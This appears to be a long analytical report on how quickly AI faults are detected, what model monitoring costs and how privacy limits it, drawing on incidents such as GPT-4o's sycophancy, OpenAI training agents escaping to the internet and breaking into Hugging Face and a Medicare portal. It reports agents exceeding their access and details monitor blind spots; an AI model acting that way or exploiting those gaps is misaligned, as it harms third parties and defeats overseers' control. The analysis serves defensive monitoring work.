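OpenAI recognized the problem with GPT-4o within three days, much faster than Anthropic's three weeks or so. The difference is probably due more to the kind of change than to the quality of the monitoring. Anyone who reads a reply can notice flattery, and the rollout was complete by the second day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread public complaints before the rollback. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it watched that weekend, but has not said publicly whether users or its own staff noticed first.

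OpenAI had also weighed its expert testers' doubts before the launch. It decided to go ahead based on the trial with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on the same kind of rating. OpenAI believes this signal helped weaken the one that had limited sycophancy. A model trained to win approval tends to do well on a test of approval, so a larger trial might only have made the company more confident in the update.

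In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and gave no timeline. It disclosed the dates and the testers' doubts in its second account, on 2 May. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes a 29 April post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a latency of three days exposed many people to the fault.

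### Claude Code and the trouble with reproducing a complaint

Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the first of its three changes to Claude Code, but little of that time was detection latency. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program look frozen, and it told users about the change inside the product. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. When users complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find and change. Most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored the higher one. A better monitor could have measured the loss of quality more precisely, but Anthropic would still have had to decide whether the shorter waits justified that loss.

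The caching bug of 26 March is closer to a failure of detection. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, one by hiding it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week, leaving at most eight of the fifteen days to notice the problem and ship the fix.

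The bug also stopped requests in the affected sessions from reusing stored text. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Cache misses can be counted without judging the quality of answers, so a chart of them for resumed sessions might have revealed the change long before anyone could prove that the answers had become worse.

Several weeks of internal testing found nothing wrong with the third change, the limit on reply length. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One of these showed the 3% drop. The company has promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every future change to the Claude Code prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version, since many had been using a version for testing new features.

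Users could not easily have identified the causes either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the program and which features they relied on.

They also disagreed with Anthropic about when the problem began. Stella Laurenzo published her analysis of session files on 2 April and blamed "the Feb updates", according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). The earliest cause that Anthropic has acknowledged dates from 4 March. Some users may have been reacting to Opus 4.6, a new model that Anthropic introduced to Claude Code in February. If there was a separate fault in February, nobody has published its cause, and its latency is unknown.

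### Alarms that did not stop the agents

In the seven weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, OpenAI's staff and security tools noticed parts of the agents' behaviour three times.

The first time was around 26 May, when agents in training gained internet access they were not supposed to have. An internal team observed some of this activity. In its account of that period, OpenAI mentions no decision to intervene.

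On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents had by then taken control of an internal software service, and on 4 July their activity made it unavailable. After another alert on 5 July, responders found the evidence of the takeover, and OpenAI took the service offline the same day. It made repairs and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. Incident response leaders did not yet know how the agents had been communicating with one another, or how much that mattered.

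The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 about activity in OpenAI's research systems, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. They linked this activity to the intrusion on 20 July, when they found that credentials in the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

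The latency of this episode ranges from zero to 55 days, depending on which events count as the onset and the alarm. For the internet access that began in May, it is about zero if the team's observation that month counts as the alarm, and 55 days if the discovery on 20 July does. For the intrusion alone, it is nine days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* put the time between the first problem and OpenAI's realization at a week or more. That is still correct as a minimum, but the dates OpenAI published in August allow a figure almost eight times as long.

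A single figure also doesn't distinguish a failure to detect a change from a failure to act on an alert. The alert of 27 June was correct, arrived within about a day of the takeover and reached people who identified its source. Faster detection would have changed little, because they had an innocent explanation: hacking is expected in a test of hacking skills. If nearly all alerts from such tests are harmless, staff who dismiss them will usually be right, so the operator needs a rule about which findings must stop a run regardless of the explanation. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

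Detection was slow from 8 to 19 July. Agents had internet access again for eleven and a half days before the next alert, which concerned OpenAI's own systems. The intrusion into Hugging Face never triggered an alarm at OpenAI. More coverage of the research workloads could have shortened the delay.

Response time also depends on how it is defined. OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, and the agents kept extending their access in the meantime. It blocked the test entirely on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

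Hugging Face, the victim, did better, though its exact detection latency is unclear. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week" with help from a language model that sorts security signals. The Decoder puts the roughly 17,600 recorded actions within two and a half days, while noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives four and a half. If the activity ended on 13 July, it began on about 11 July by the first count and 9 July by the second.

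The intruders had moved through several of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Afterwards the company changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a signal may not have reached anyone until Monday. The company first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial language models, but their safety filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. It then switched to a model on its own machines and finished in hours a task that it says would normally take days.

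### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claimed only in hindsight that the revised monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is also weaker than it may seem.

The first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's production systems came at 04:38 on 11 July, so a page "more than a day" earlier would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. The agents had regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, so a monitor with a latency of up to 52 hours from that point would satisfy the claim. OpenAI does not specify which "initial relevant activity" the monitor would have caught, which might have been the internet access itself or something later. The claim also does not establish whether the monitor would have raised an alarm about the events of May and June.

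OpenAI also gives no false-alarm figure. A monitor that pages staff about every hacking test would have caught this one too, but staff would soon have learned to ignore its alerts. OpenAI could support the claim by running the monitor on stored sessions that nobody used to revise it, including harmless ones, and publishing how many it flags and how soon.

No outside investigator has confirmed the claim either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the company's 37-page document and a 91-page independent analysis, both published on 26 August. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, produced the independent analysis, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had not seen OpenAI's document before publication, and their task did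 not include checking its claims, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The evidence about who saw which alarm, and why the runs continued, therefore comes only from OpenAI.

Even a page on 9 July would only have raised an alarm. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity addresses the failure on 27 June more directly. Responders that day knew the activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause it.

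### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, while the events at OpenAI were still under way, another of its models got around access restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The model, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) describes as a research model, was collecting information on public health spending in Australia.

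OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, about eight weeks later, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September, 84 days after the access and almost four weeks after the discovery, it emailed a public inbox of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and TechCrunch, OpenAI wanted to complete its investigation before informing the agencies, and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

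More delay followed on the Australian side. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. It informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security, on 15 September, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* also notes. It first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The government's latency was 85 days, because it learned of the access only by reading the email.

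Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026) reports that the portal repeatedly refused the model's requests before the model found another way in. An ordinary security alert can detect a burst of refused requests. A government task force will investigate why nobody noticed, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian-language report based on Reuters.

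The model's actions are still partly in dispute. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the model accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to a server, which the company has not confirmed. Neither side has found evidence that the model accessed personal records.

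OpenAI discovered the access after eight weeks only because an unrelated incident led it to review its old runs. Without that review, the access might still be unknown. Other cases have also come to light late. Common Dreams reports that Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found that OpenAI's models had tried and failed in May to break into a university's digital library and a public data site. OpenAI had not disclosed these attempts. The company disclosed only in September that its models had broken into RubyGems, an online coding service, earlier in the year. According to The Insider, Google has also acknowledged that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during tests in May.

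### Who noticed first, and which cases we never hear about

Outsiders noticed first in at least three of the five main episodes. Users reported both declines at Anthropic before the company had confirmed anything, and Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew of it, though OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs. It is unclear who first noticed the GPT-4o problem. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the problem, not the Australian government.

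People inside the companies often had an ordinary explanation for what they saw. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic could not at first distinguish early complaints from normal variation in feedback. OpenAI's responders attributed the activity of 27 June to a test. Before the GPT-4o launch, some testers had been more concerned about a change in tone. In all three product cases, reassuring evaluations made such explanations easier to accept. An operator might therefore learn more by asking what evidence would rule out the ordinary explanation than by collecting more complaints.

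These five episodes do not show the typical latency, because companies seldom publish reports on faults they caught in ten minutes and can't publish reports on faults nobody has found. Suppose an operator has 100 faults in a year. Its monitors catch 80 within an hour, and it fixes them without an announcement. Users notice another 15 after ten days and complain in public, and the operator publishes a postmortem for each. Nobody ever notices the last five. The published record would contain 15 incidents, all first noticed by outsiders, with a latency of ten days. Across all 100 faults, the median latency is under an hour, outsiders noticed 15% first, and the average latency has no finite value because five faults are never detected.

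Public complaints often prompt postmortems, so published cases will tend to overstate the share of faults that outsiders noticed first. The latencies of recent incidents will tend to be too short, because a list made in autumn 2026 can include a fault that began that July and took a week to find, but not one that takes a year.

Larger collections have the same problem. Bajaj found that 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents were silent, and she reports 52% for a full set of 50. The other 14 are synthetic composites rather than documented events, so their agreement with the 53% figure does not independently support it. Bajaj discloses that the second annotator, whose labels she used to check her own, also wrote one of the studies she relies on.

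## What does monitoring cost, and where is the money best spent?

Reading more traffic might have shortened several of these delays, but it would have cost more. An operator pays for the monitor's computing, for storing the records it reads, and for the people who check its alarms. Users may also have to wait while a monitor checks an action before it goes ahead.

### Computing and storage

Most of the computing cost of a language-model monitor comes from the tokens it reads and writes. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, express the cost of monitoring one session as

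$$\text{cost}=\kappa_{\text{in}}\sum_{t}\ell(V_t)+\kappa_{\text{out}}\,N_s\sum_{t}\ell(o_t)$$

The sums run over the moments *t* at which the monitor gives a judgement. V_t is the text it reads, o_t is the text it writes, and ℓ is the length of a text in tokens. The two κ are the price per token read and the price per token written. N_s is the number of times the monitor judges the same text, since some operators average several judgements.

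Suppose a service has 100,000 agent sessions a day, each with 40 messages of 500 tokens, and a monitor reads every session once and writes a 300-token judgement on it. Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* (2026) lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. At those prices, the monitor costs $215 a day, of which $200 is for reading two billion tokens of transcripts and $15 is for writing the judgements. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (2026) lists the same prices for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

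| Monitor | Price per million tokens, read and written | Once per session | Once, in an overnight batch | After each agent message | After each agent message, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10, $0.50 | $215 | $108 | $2,400 | $690 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2, $10 | $4,300 | $2,150 | $48,000 | $11,900 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4, $20 | $8,600 | $4,300 | $96,000 | $23,800 |

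A monitor that rereads the whole session so far after every agent message reads 210,000 tokens instead of 20,000. The total grows with roughly the square of the session's length, so monitoring a session twice as long costs about four times as much. Caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed, removes much of this cost. Anthropic's list price for rereading cached text with Opus 5.5 is a twentieth of the normal price. The table excludes any surcharge for adding text to the cache, and a developer that runs its own models pays less than list price.

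The choice of model matters even more, because Opus costs 40 times as much as Haiku. Whether a cheap model is good enough depends on the threat. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on *decomposition attacks*, in which a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, and on *prompt injections*, in which a document or tool result contains hidden instructions for the agent. Monitors that read the whole conversation kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on decomposition attacks, even with a model of only two billion parameters. On prompt injections, the AUC of the best such monitor fell from 0.98 with a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.81 with the smallest model.

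Storing the transcripts is cheap by comparison. At about four bytes per token, the transcripts in the example take up 8 gigabytes a day. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a year of transcripts costs about $58 a month.

Some organizations report much larger bills. *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability* (Dubie, 2026) describes a Cisco Splunk survey of 2,050 IT professionals in which 57% of organizations spent more on observability (collecting and analysing records of how their systems run) than on the infrastructure they were observing. Cisco Splunk sells observability software, and the survey covers IT systems in general, so I would not use the 57% to estimate the cost of monitoring an AI model's behaviour. A Splunk executive said an agent in production emits four to five times as much of this data. Even five times the storage in the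 example would cost under $300 a month, so high bills probably come from processing and searching the data, or from keeping far more of it.

### Two-stage monitoring

An operator can save most of the computing cost by having a cheap monitor read everything and pass only suspicious sessions to an expensive one. Suppose the first stage costs 1% as much as the full monitor and passes on 5% of traffic. The total is then

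$$0.01+0.05=0.06$$

or 6% of the cost of giving everything to the full monitor. If the first stage passes on 95% of the real cases, the full monitor still sees 95% of them. A random sample at the same price would contain only 6% of them. If the full monitor has a recall of 80%, effective coverage is 76% with two stages and 4.8% with the random sample.

At list prices, a first stage on Haiku 5.5 would cost $215 a day and a second on Opus 5.5 would cost $430 (5% of $8,600), for a total of $645. The operator would therefore save more by halving the share of traffic passed to the second stage than by halving the price of the first.

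The first stage of monitoring can use simple rules instead of a language model. *StepShield* (2026) describes a monitor for agents in which fixed text-matching rules settle 74.2% of steps and a language model judges the rest, at $0.0003 per step. This costs about 74% less than having the model judge every step. When the share of misbehaving agents rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps that needed the model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%, because the cost depends mainly on how complicated the harmless traffic is. However, a step counts as settled whenever the rules give a high-confidence result, so the 74.2% can include steps that the rules misjudged.

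### Behaviour that the first stage was not built to recognize

A first stage that forwards 95% of known problems to the second stage may forward almost none of an unfamiliar kind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognize requests for help with cyber attacks. The attacks in the training data were shorter than 10,000 tokens. In tests, a simple linear probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts. A more elaborate probe missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones. If either probe were the first stage, even a perfect second stage would miss the same share of long attacks, because it would never receive them. Because the researchers had thought to test long prompts, they were able to design new probes that handled them much better, one of which missed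 3% of the long attacks.

To catch problems that nobody has thought to test for, the operator can send a small random sample of all traffic to the full monitor, regardless of the first stage's result. A 1% sample raises the total cost in the first example from 6% to about 7%. If an unfamiliar behaviour occurs in one session per thousand, the sample contains about one case a day, which the full monitor can flag if its instructions are broad enough.

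The sample also shows whether the first stage is as good as the operator believes. Suppose that after 20 days the full monitor has found 20 real cases in the sample, and the first stage had forwarded only 12 of them. The first stage's recall is then about 60%. With so few cases, it could be from 36% to 81%, but 95% is very unlikely. A 1% sample could still miss very rare behaviour for months.

A cheap monitor can also fail when the monitored model changes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports on a monitor calibrated on agents running Qwen2.5 7B, a small model. On agents running Llama 3.1 8B, its AUC was 0.527, hardly better than chance, and it gave false alarms on 75% of healthy activity. Recalibrating it on the new model raised its AUC to 0.885. An operator should therefore budget for recalibrating the first stage with every model update, when drift is also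 most likely.

### Measured overheads

The most detailed figures from a developer concern Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*. These models check conversations for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and block the answer if they find any. The first prototype was far too sensitive and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an improved version that added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, the system with this version blocked 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards. It also refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations. That is only 19 conversations, so the true rate could easily be 0.2% or 0.55%.

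*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. The table shows the compute each one uses as a percentage of what the older design uses, not of what the protected model uses.

| Design | Traffic that reaches the main classifier | Computing cost | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | All | 100% | 0.073% |
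| One classifier that reads question and answer together | All | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, the first a smaller language model | About 10% | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, the first a probe | About 5.5% | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the third design, the first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the total cost because it read every exchange, while the second read only a tenth of them. Replacing the first stage with a probe, which reuses numbers the protected model has already computed, made that stage almost free and cut the total cost by a factor of eight. Staging explains only part of the saving between the second design and the third, because a newer, more efficient main classifier would have cut the cost to a third by itself.

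Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the cost of the final classifier design at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The percentage depends on the model being protected. Opus 4 cost five times as much as Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's 2025 price list, so the same classifier would add about 5% to the cost of running Sonnet 4 if computing costs follow prices.

Anthropic also says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the older design, and compared with that figure, the rate fell by about a third. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, during which the system made its decisions without acting on them. Some of the queries it would have refused may have been real attempts to misuse the model, so it would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of all queries. Recall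 on real traffic is unknown.

Probes perform less well on their own. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The probes cost about a millionth as much as a language-model monitor. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. Neither monitor would be acceptable if every flag interrupted a user. If a flag only triggers a second check, the operator can accept a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% and catch many more cases, but the second stage then has to read at least that share of the harmless traffic. This may be why combining probes with a language model made monitoring only two to three times cheaper at equal performance, compared with sixteen times in the worked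 example.

Google DeepMind got a larger saving by combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of its cheaper models. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, and the margins of uncertainty were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The table gives error rates for the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected and for Flash, each used alone.

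| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. The error rates come from test data and may differ in production.

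### Reviewers' time

Reviewing alarms can cost more than running the models that raise them. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, 100,000 sessions a day produce 500 false alarms. If each takes five minutes to review at $50 an hour, that is about 42 hours of work and $2,100 a day, more than three times the $645 for two-stage monitoring. If ten sessions a day are harmful and the monitors catch eight of them, reviewers find about one harmful session for every 64 alarms they check.

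Suppose the operator has two reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on alarms. Together they can check 144 alarms a day, so the operator has to raise the threshold until the false-positive rate is about 0.14%. The detector then also misses more real cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures this trade-off for agents that falsely claim to have completed a task. The detector caught 72% of these false claims when it flagged 10% of sessions, and 51% when it flagged 5%. At the 10% setting, half of its flags were wrong.

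These figures imply that about 69 of every 1,000 sessions contained a false claim. The 50 most suspicious sessions include about 35 of these, and the next 50 include only about 15. At five minutes per review, the first 35 cases take about seven minutes each to find, and the next 15 take about 17 minutes each. Serious misconduct is likely to be much rarer than false claims of success, so reviewers would need far longer to find each case.

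In the same test, the best language-model judge caught 6% of false claims when it flagged 5% of sessions and 13% when it flagged 10%. Doubling the reviewers' work gained seven percentage points, while replacing the judge with the better detector gained 45 with no extra reviews. An operator with a weak monitor should probably improve it before hiring more people to check its alarms.

Another automatic check can save reviewers' time. Claude Fable 5.1, which costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, could reread all 508 alarms for about $109. If it dismissed 80% of the false alarms but also 5% of the real cases, review would take about nine hours a day instead of 42, saving around $1,700.

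Published recall is often measured at false-positive rates that would require more review than an operator can afford. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false-positive rate of up to 10%. At 100,000 sessions a day, a 10% rate would mean 10,000 alarms and 833 hours of review. Raising the threshold doesn't always help, because one monitor they built gave its highest possible score to about a quarter of harmless sessions, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate below that. Most of the models they tested as monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

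An operator also has to know whether a false-positive rate is per call or per session. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe meant to catch agents that leak information. With a threshold set to flag 5% of calls to the model, 59% of sessions contained at least one flag. The figure would have been 69% if the calls had been independent, but flags tended to fall in the same sessions. An operator with 100,000 sessions a day who mistook the 5% for a per-session rate would plan for 5,000 flagged sessions a day and get 59,000.

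### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A monitor can check each action before it happens, read the session within minutes of its end, or process everything in a daily batch. The next table compares the cost of each with the harm it prevents, using Opus 5.5 and the same sessions as before. It assumes each check before an action delays the agent by two seconds and staff act on an alarm immediately. The percentages apply only to cases the monitor recognizes.

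| | Before each action | 30 minutes after the session | Once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost per session | $0.24 | $0.09 | $0.04 |
| Delay for the user | 40 seconds | None | None |
| Harm prevented: the agent emails a secret file to an outsider | All | None | None |
| Harm prevented: the agent leaks a password, which an intruder uses over the next ten hours | All | 95% | 21% on average |
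| Harm prevented: a fault does the same damage every day for a month unless someone fixes it | All | Over 99% | 98% on average |

Daily review prevents nearly as much harm from a lasting fault as blocking does, at less than a fifth of the computing cost. Reviewing a single irreversible act afterward prevents none of its harm, though it can still lead the operator to fix the cause. Blocking also adds delay, and forty seconds in each of 100,000 daily sessions adds up to about 1,100 hours of waiting a day.

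Blocking usually needs a higher threshold than later review, because a false alarm stops somebody's work. If each check has a false-positive rate of 0.5% and errors are independent, 20 checks interrupt 9.5% of harmless sessions. To interrupt only 0.5% of them, the operator would need a false-positive rate of 0.025% per check, which would lower recall. The percentages in the blocking column therefore probably apply to fewer cases than those for later review.

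A monitor that blocks actions also has to flag a session at the right moment, which Pramod and colleagues define as any point from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the action that completes the harmful goal. On decomposition attacks, a monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the agent's latest action flagged 94% of harmful sessions, but only 43% at the right moment. Nearly all the other flags came too early. This standard seems strict to me, since an early block still prevents the harm. Of 21 early flags that were checked, 20 came after something harmful had appeared in the conversation. But a reviewer who looks at an early flag may see that the agent has only searched the web or drafted an email, and let it continue.

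An operator can spend less on blocking by using it only for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending data outside the company or deleting files, and reviewing the rest later. If one agent message in 20 contains such an action, a typical session needs one check, which costs about $0.05 and delays the user by two seconds. The operator then depends on a correct list of these actions. For example, a monitor that checks only the delete command will miss an agent that deletes the same files with a script.

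## What does privacy take away, and how much can be recovered?

An operator that can afford to monitor everything may not have the right to read it. Customers run models on their own machines, sign contracts that forbid storage, and expect the provider's staff not to browse their conversations. These arrangements worsen coverage and detection latency in different ways.

### Traffic that nobody reads, keeps or opens

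When a company downloads a model's published weights and runs them itself, the developer receives no traffic. Some hosted services are designed to let the operator see almost as little. Apple, for example, built Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle harder AI requests from its phones, so that its own staff cannot read those requests.

Unreadable traffic lowers traffic coverage, but how much this matters depends on where a fault occurs. Suppose 20% of a service's 100,000 daily interactions are unreadable, and the monitor can check 1,000 outputs a day. It can take all 1,000 from the readable 80%, so the detection latency for a fault that affects the whole service doesn't change. If the fault occurs only in the unreadable 20%, no monitor will raise an alarm, and the operator has to wait for a user to complain.

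Under zero data retention, the provider can score a request while answering it but keeps no text afterwards, so traffic coverage can still be 100%. Detecting a lasting change in a known behaviour doesn't require stored text either, because CUSUM keeps only a running sum. But the provider can't rescore last month's outputs with a better judge, search them for a newly discovered fault or work out when that fault began.

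Zero data retention also lowers recall for misuse that spans many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. If an attacker sends 300 and a classifier flags 2% of them, the account gets six flags. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a harmless account with 300 requests gets 1.5 flags on average. But among 10,000 such accounts, about 45 will get six or more by chance. Stored flag counts therefore narrow the search to a few dozen accounts, and a person or program needs the text of the requests to see which account sent 300 versions of the same question.

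When a provider keeps traffic but restricts its staff from reading it, this mainly lengthens response time. During the 2025 faults in Claude, Anthropic's internal controls limited how and when engineers could read conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. This kept engineers from examining the bad replies they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Anthropic did not estimate how many days this added, and the delay had several other causes.

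### What the providers keep

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required business customers who previously had zero data retention to accept 30 days of storage if they want to use its most capable models. By November, the list in *Covered Models* had grown to six models, ranging from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models, although on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud the stored data stays with the cloud provider. Customers who can't accept the rule may keep using older models under their existing terms.

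OpenAI stores logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days by default. Approved API customers can have their content excluded through Zero Data Retention or the similar Modified Abuse Monitoring option. However, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for these options for particular customers, with advance written notice. This makes its terms closer to Anthropic's than the public contrast between the two companies suggests, though Anthropic's rule covers everyone by default and OpenAI's applies case by case.

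| Arrangement | Content stored | People who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, zero data retention | None after the answer, but flagged content for up to two years | Approved reviewers, if flagged |
| Anthropic, covered models | All prompts and outputs, for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers, through a logged process |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | None, except images that may show child sexual abuse | Reviewers of those images |
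| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | None, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | OpenAI's reviewers |

For Google, Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* reports only that Gemini services can offer zero data retention under specific conditions.

An operator can't work out how much traffic it stores just by counting customers with zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the arrangement doesn't cover some features that these customers can use. Batch processing keeps data for 29 days, and code execution keeps it for up to 30. For consumer accounts, Anthropic removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but it may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years if the user allows training on them.

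Retention can also depend on region. For instance, OpenAI requires customers who want their data stored in Australia, Canada or Japan to use Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring. If a fault affects only these customers' traffic, OpenAI will have no stored text from that traffic, except what individual features keep.

Thirty days is also shorter than some detection latencies in real incidents. OpenAI found its model's access to the Australian Medicare portal about eight weeks later, by reviewing old internal runs. Under a strict 30-day limit, those records would have been gone.

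### Showing people only the flagged cases

The simplest remedy is to have a software monitor read and score every session and let staff open only those above a threshold, so that people read very little. Tarre reports that OpenAI presents its monitor of internal coding agents partly as a privacy measure for this reason.

Anthropic applies a similar rule to the conversations it retains from covered models. By default, no employee can read them. When its systems flag a conversation, an approved reviewer from a small group can open it, and the access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter.

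This arrangement makes recall hard to measure. As an earlier example showed, reviewers might have to read about 60,000 unflagged sessions to show that a monitor catches at least half of a rare behaviour, and they can't do this if they may open only flagged sessions. The operator can still use planted cases or ask some users for permission to read their conversations, though users who agree may avoid the subjects that matter most.

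### Looking for patterns in text the provider doesn't hold

In 2026 both companies announced systems that search for misuse across many requests while the customer keeps control of the text. Anthropic calls its version Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing. They work in similar steps:

1. The customer stores prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the encrypted text and the customer holds the keys.
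2. The provider's software examines related requests together. Anthropic's looks through a rolling window for signs of cyber or biological weapons development and of stolen credentials.
3. The customer receives the alert. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI itself learns only the type of activity and its severity.
4. The customer's own staff investigate, and can choose to share the text if they want to appeal.

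Neither Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* nor OpenAI's announcement gives a recall or a false-positive rate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out in August that OpenAI had not explained how it would handle false positives. How a provider handles them could matter a great deal, because in the earlier example of two-stage monitoring, a provider that suspended accounts on an alarm alone would be wrong 63 times out of 64.

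Leaving the judgement to the customer makes sense when an outsider has stolen the customer's credentials, because the customer wants to know about the misuse. It works less well if the customer, or the manager who receives the alerts, is responsible for the misuse. The provider also can't calculate its detection latency unless customers report which alerts were correct, because otherwise it knows when its software raised an alarm but not whether any misuse occurred.

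Storage costs are unlikely to be the obstacle. Keeping thirty days of the transcripts from the earlier cost example would cost a customer around $5 a month, plus the cloud provider's charges for reading and moving the data.

### Summaries of many conversations

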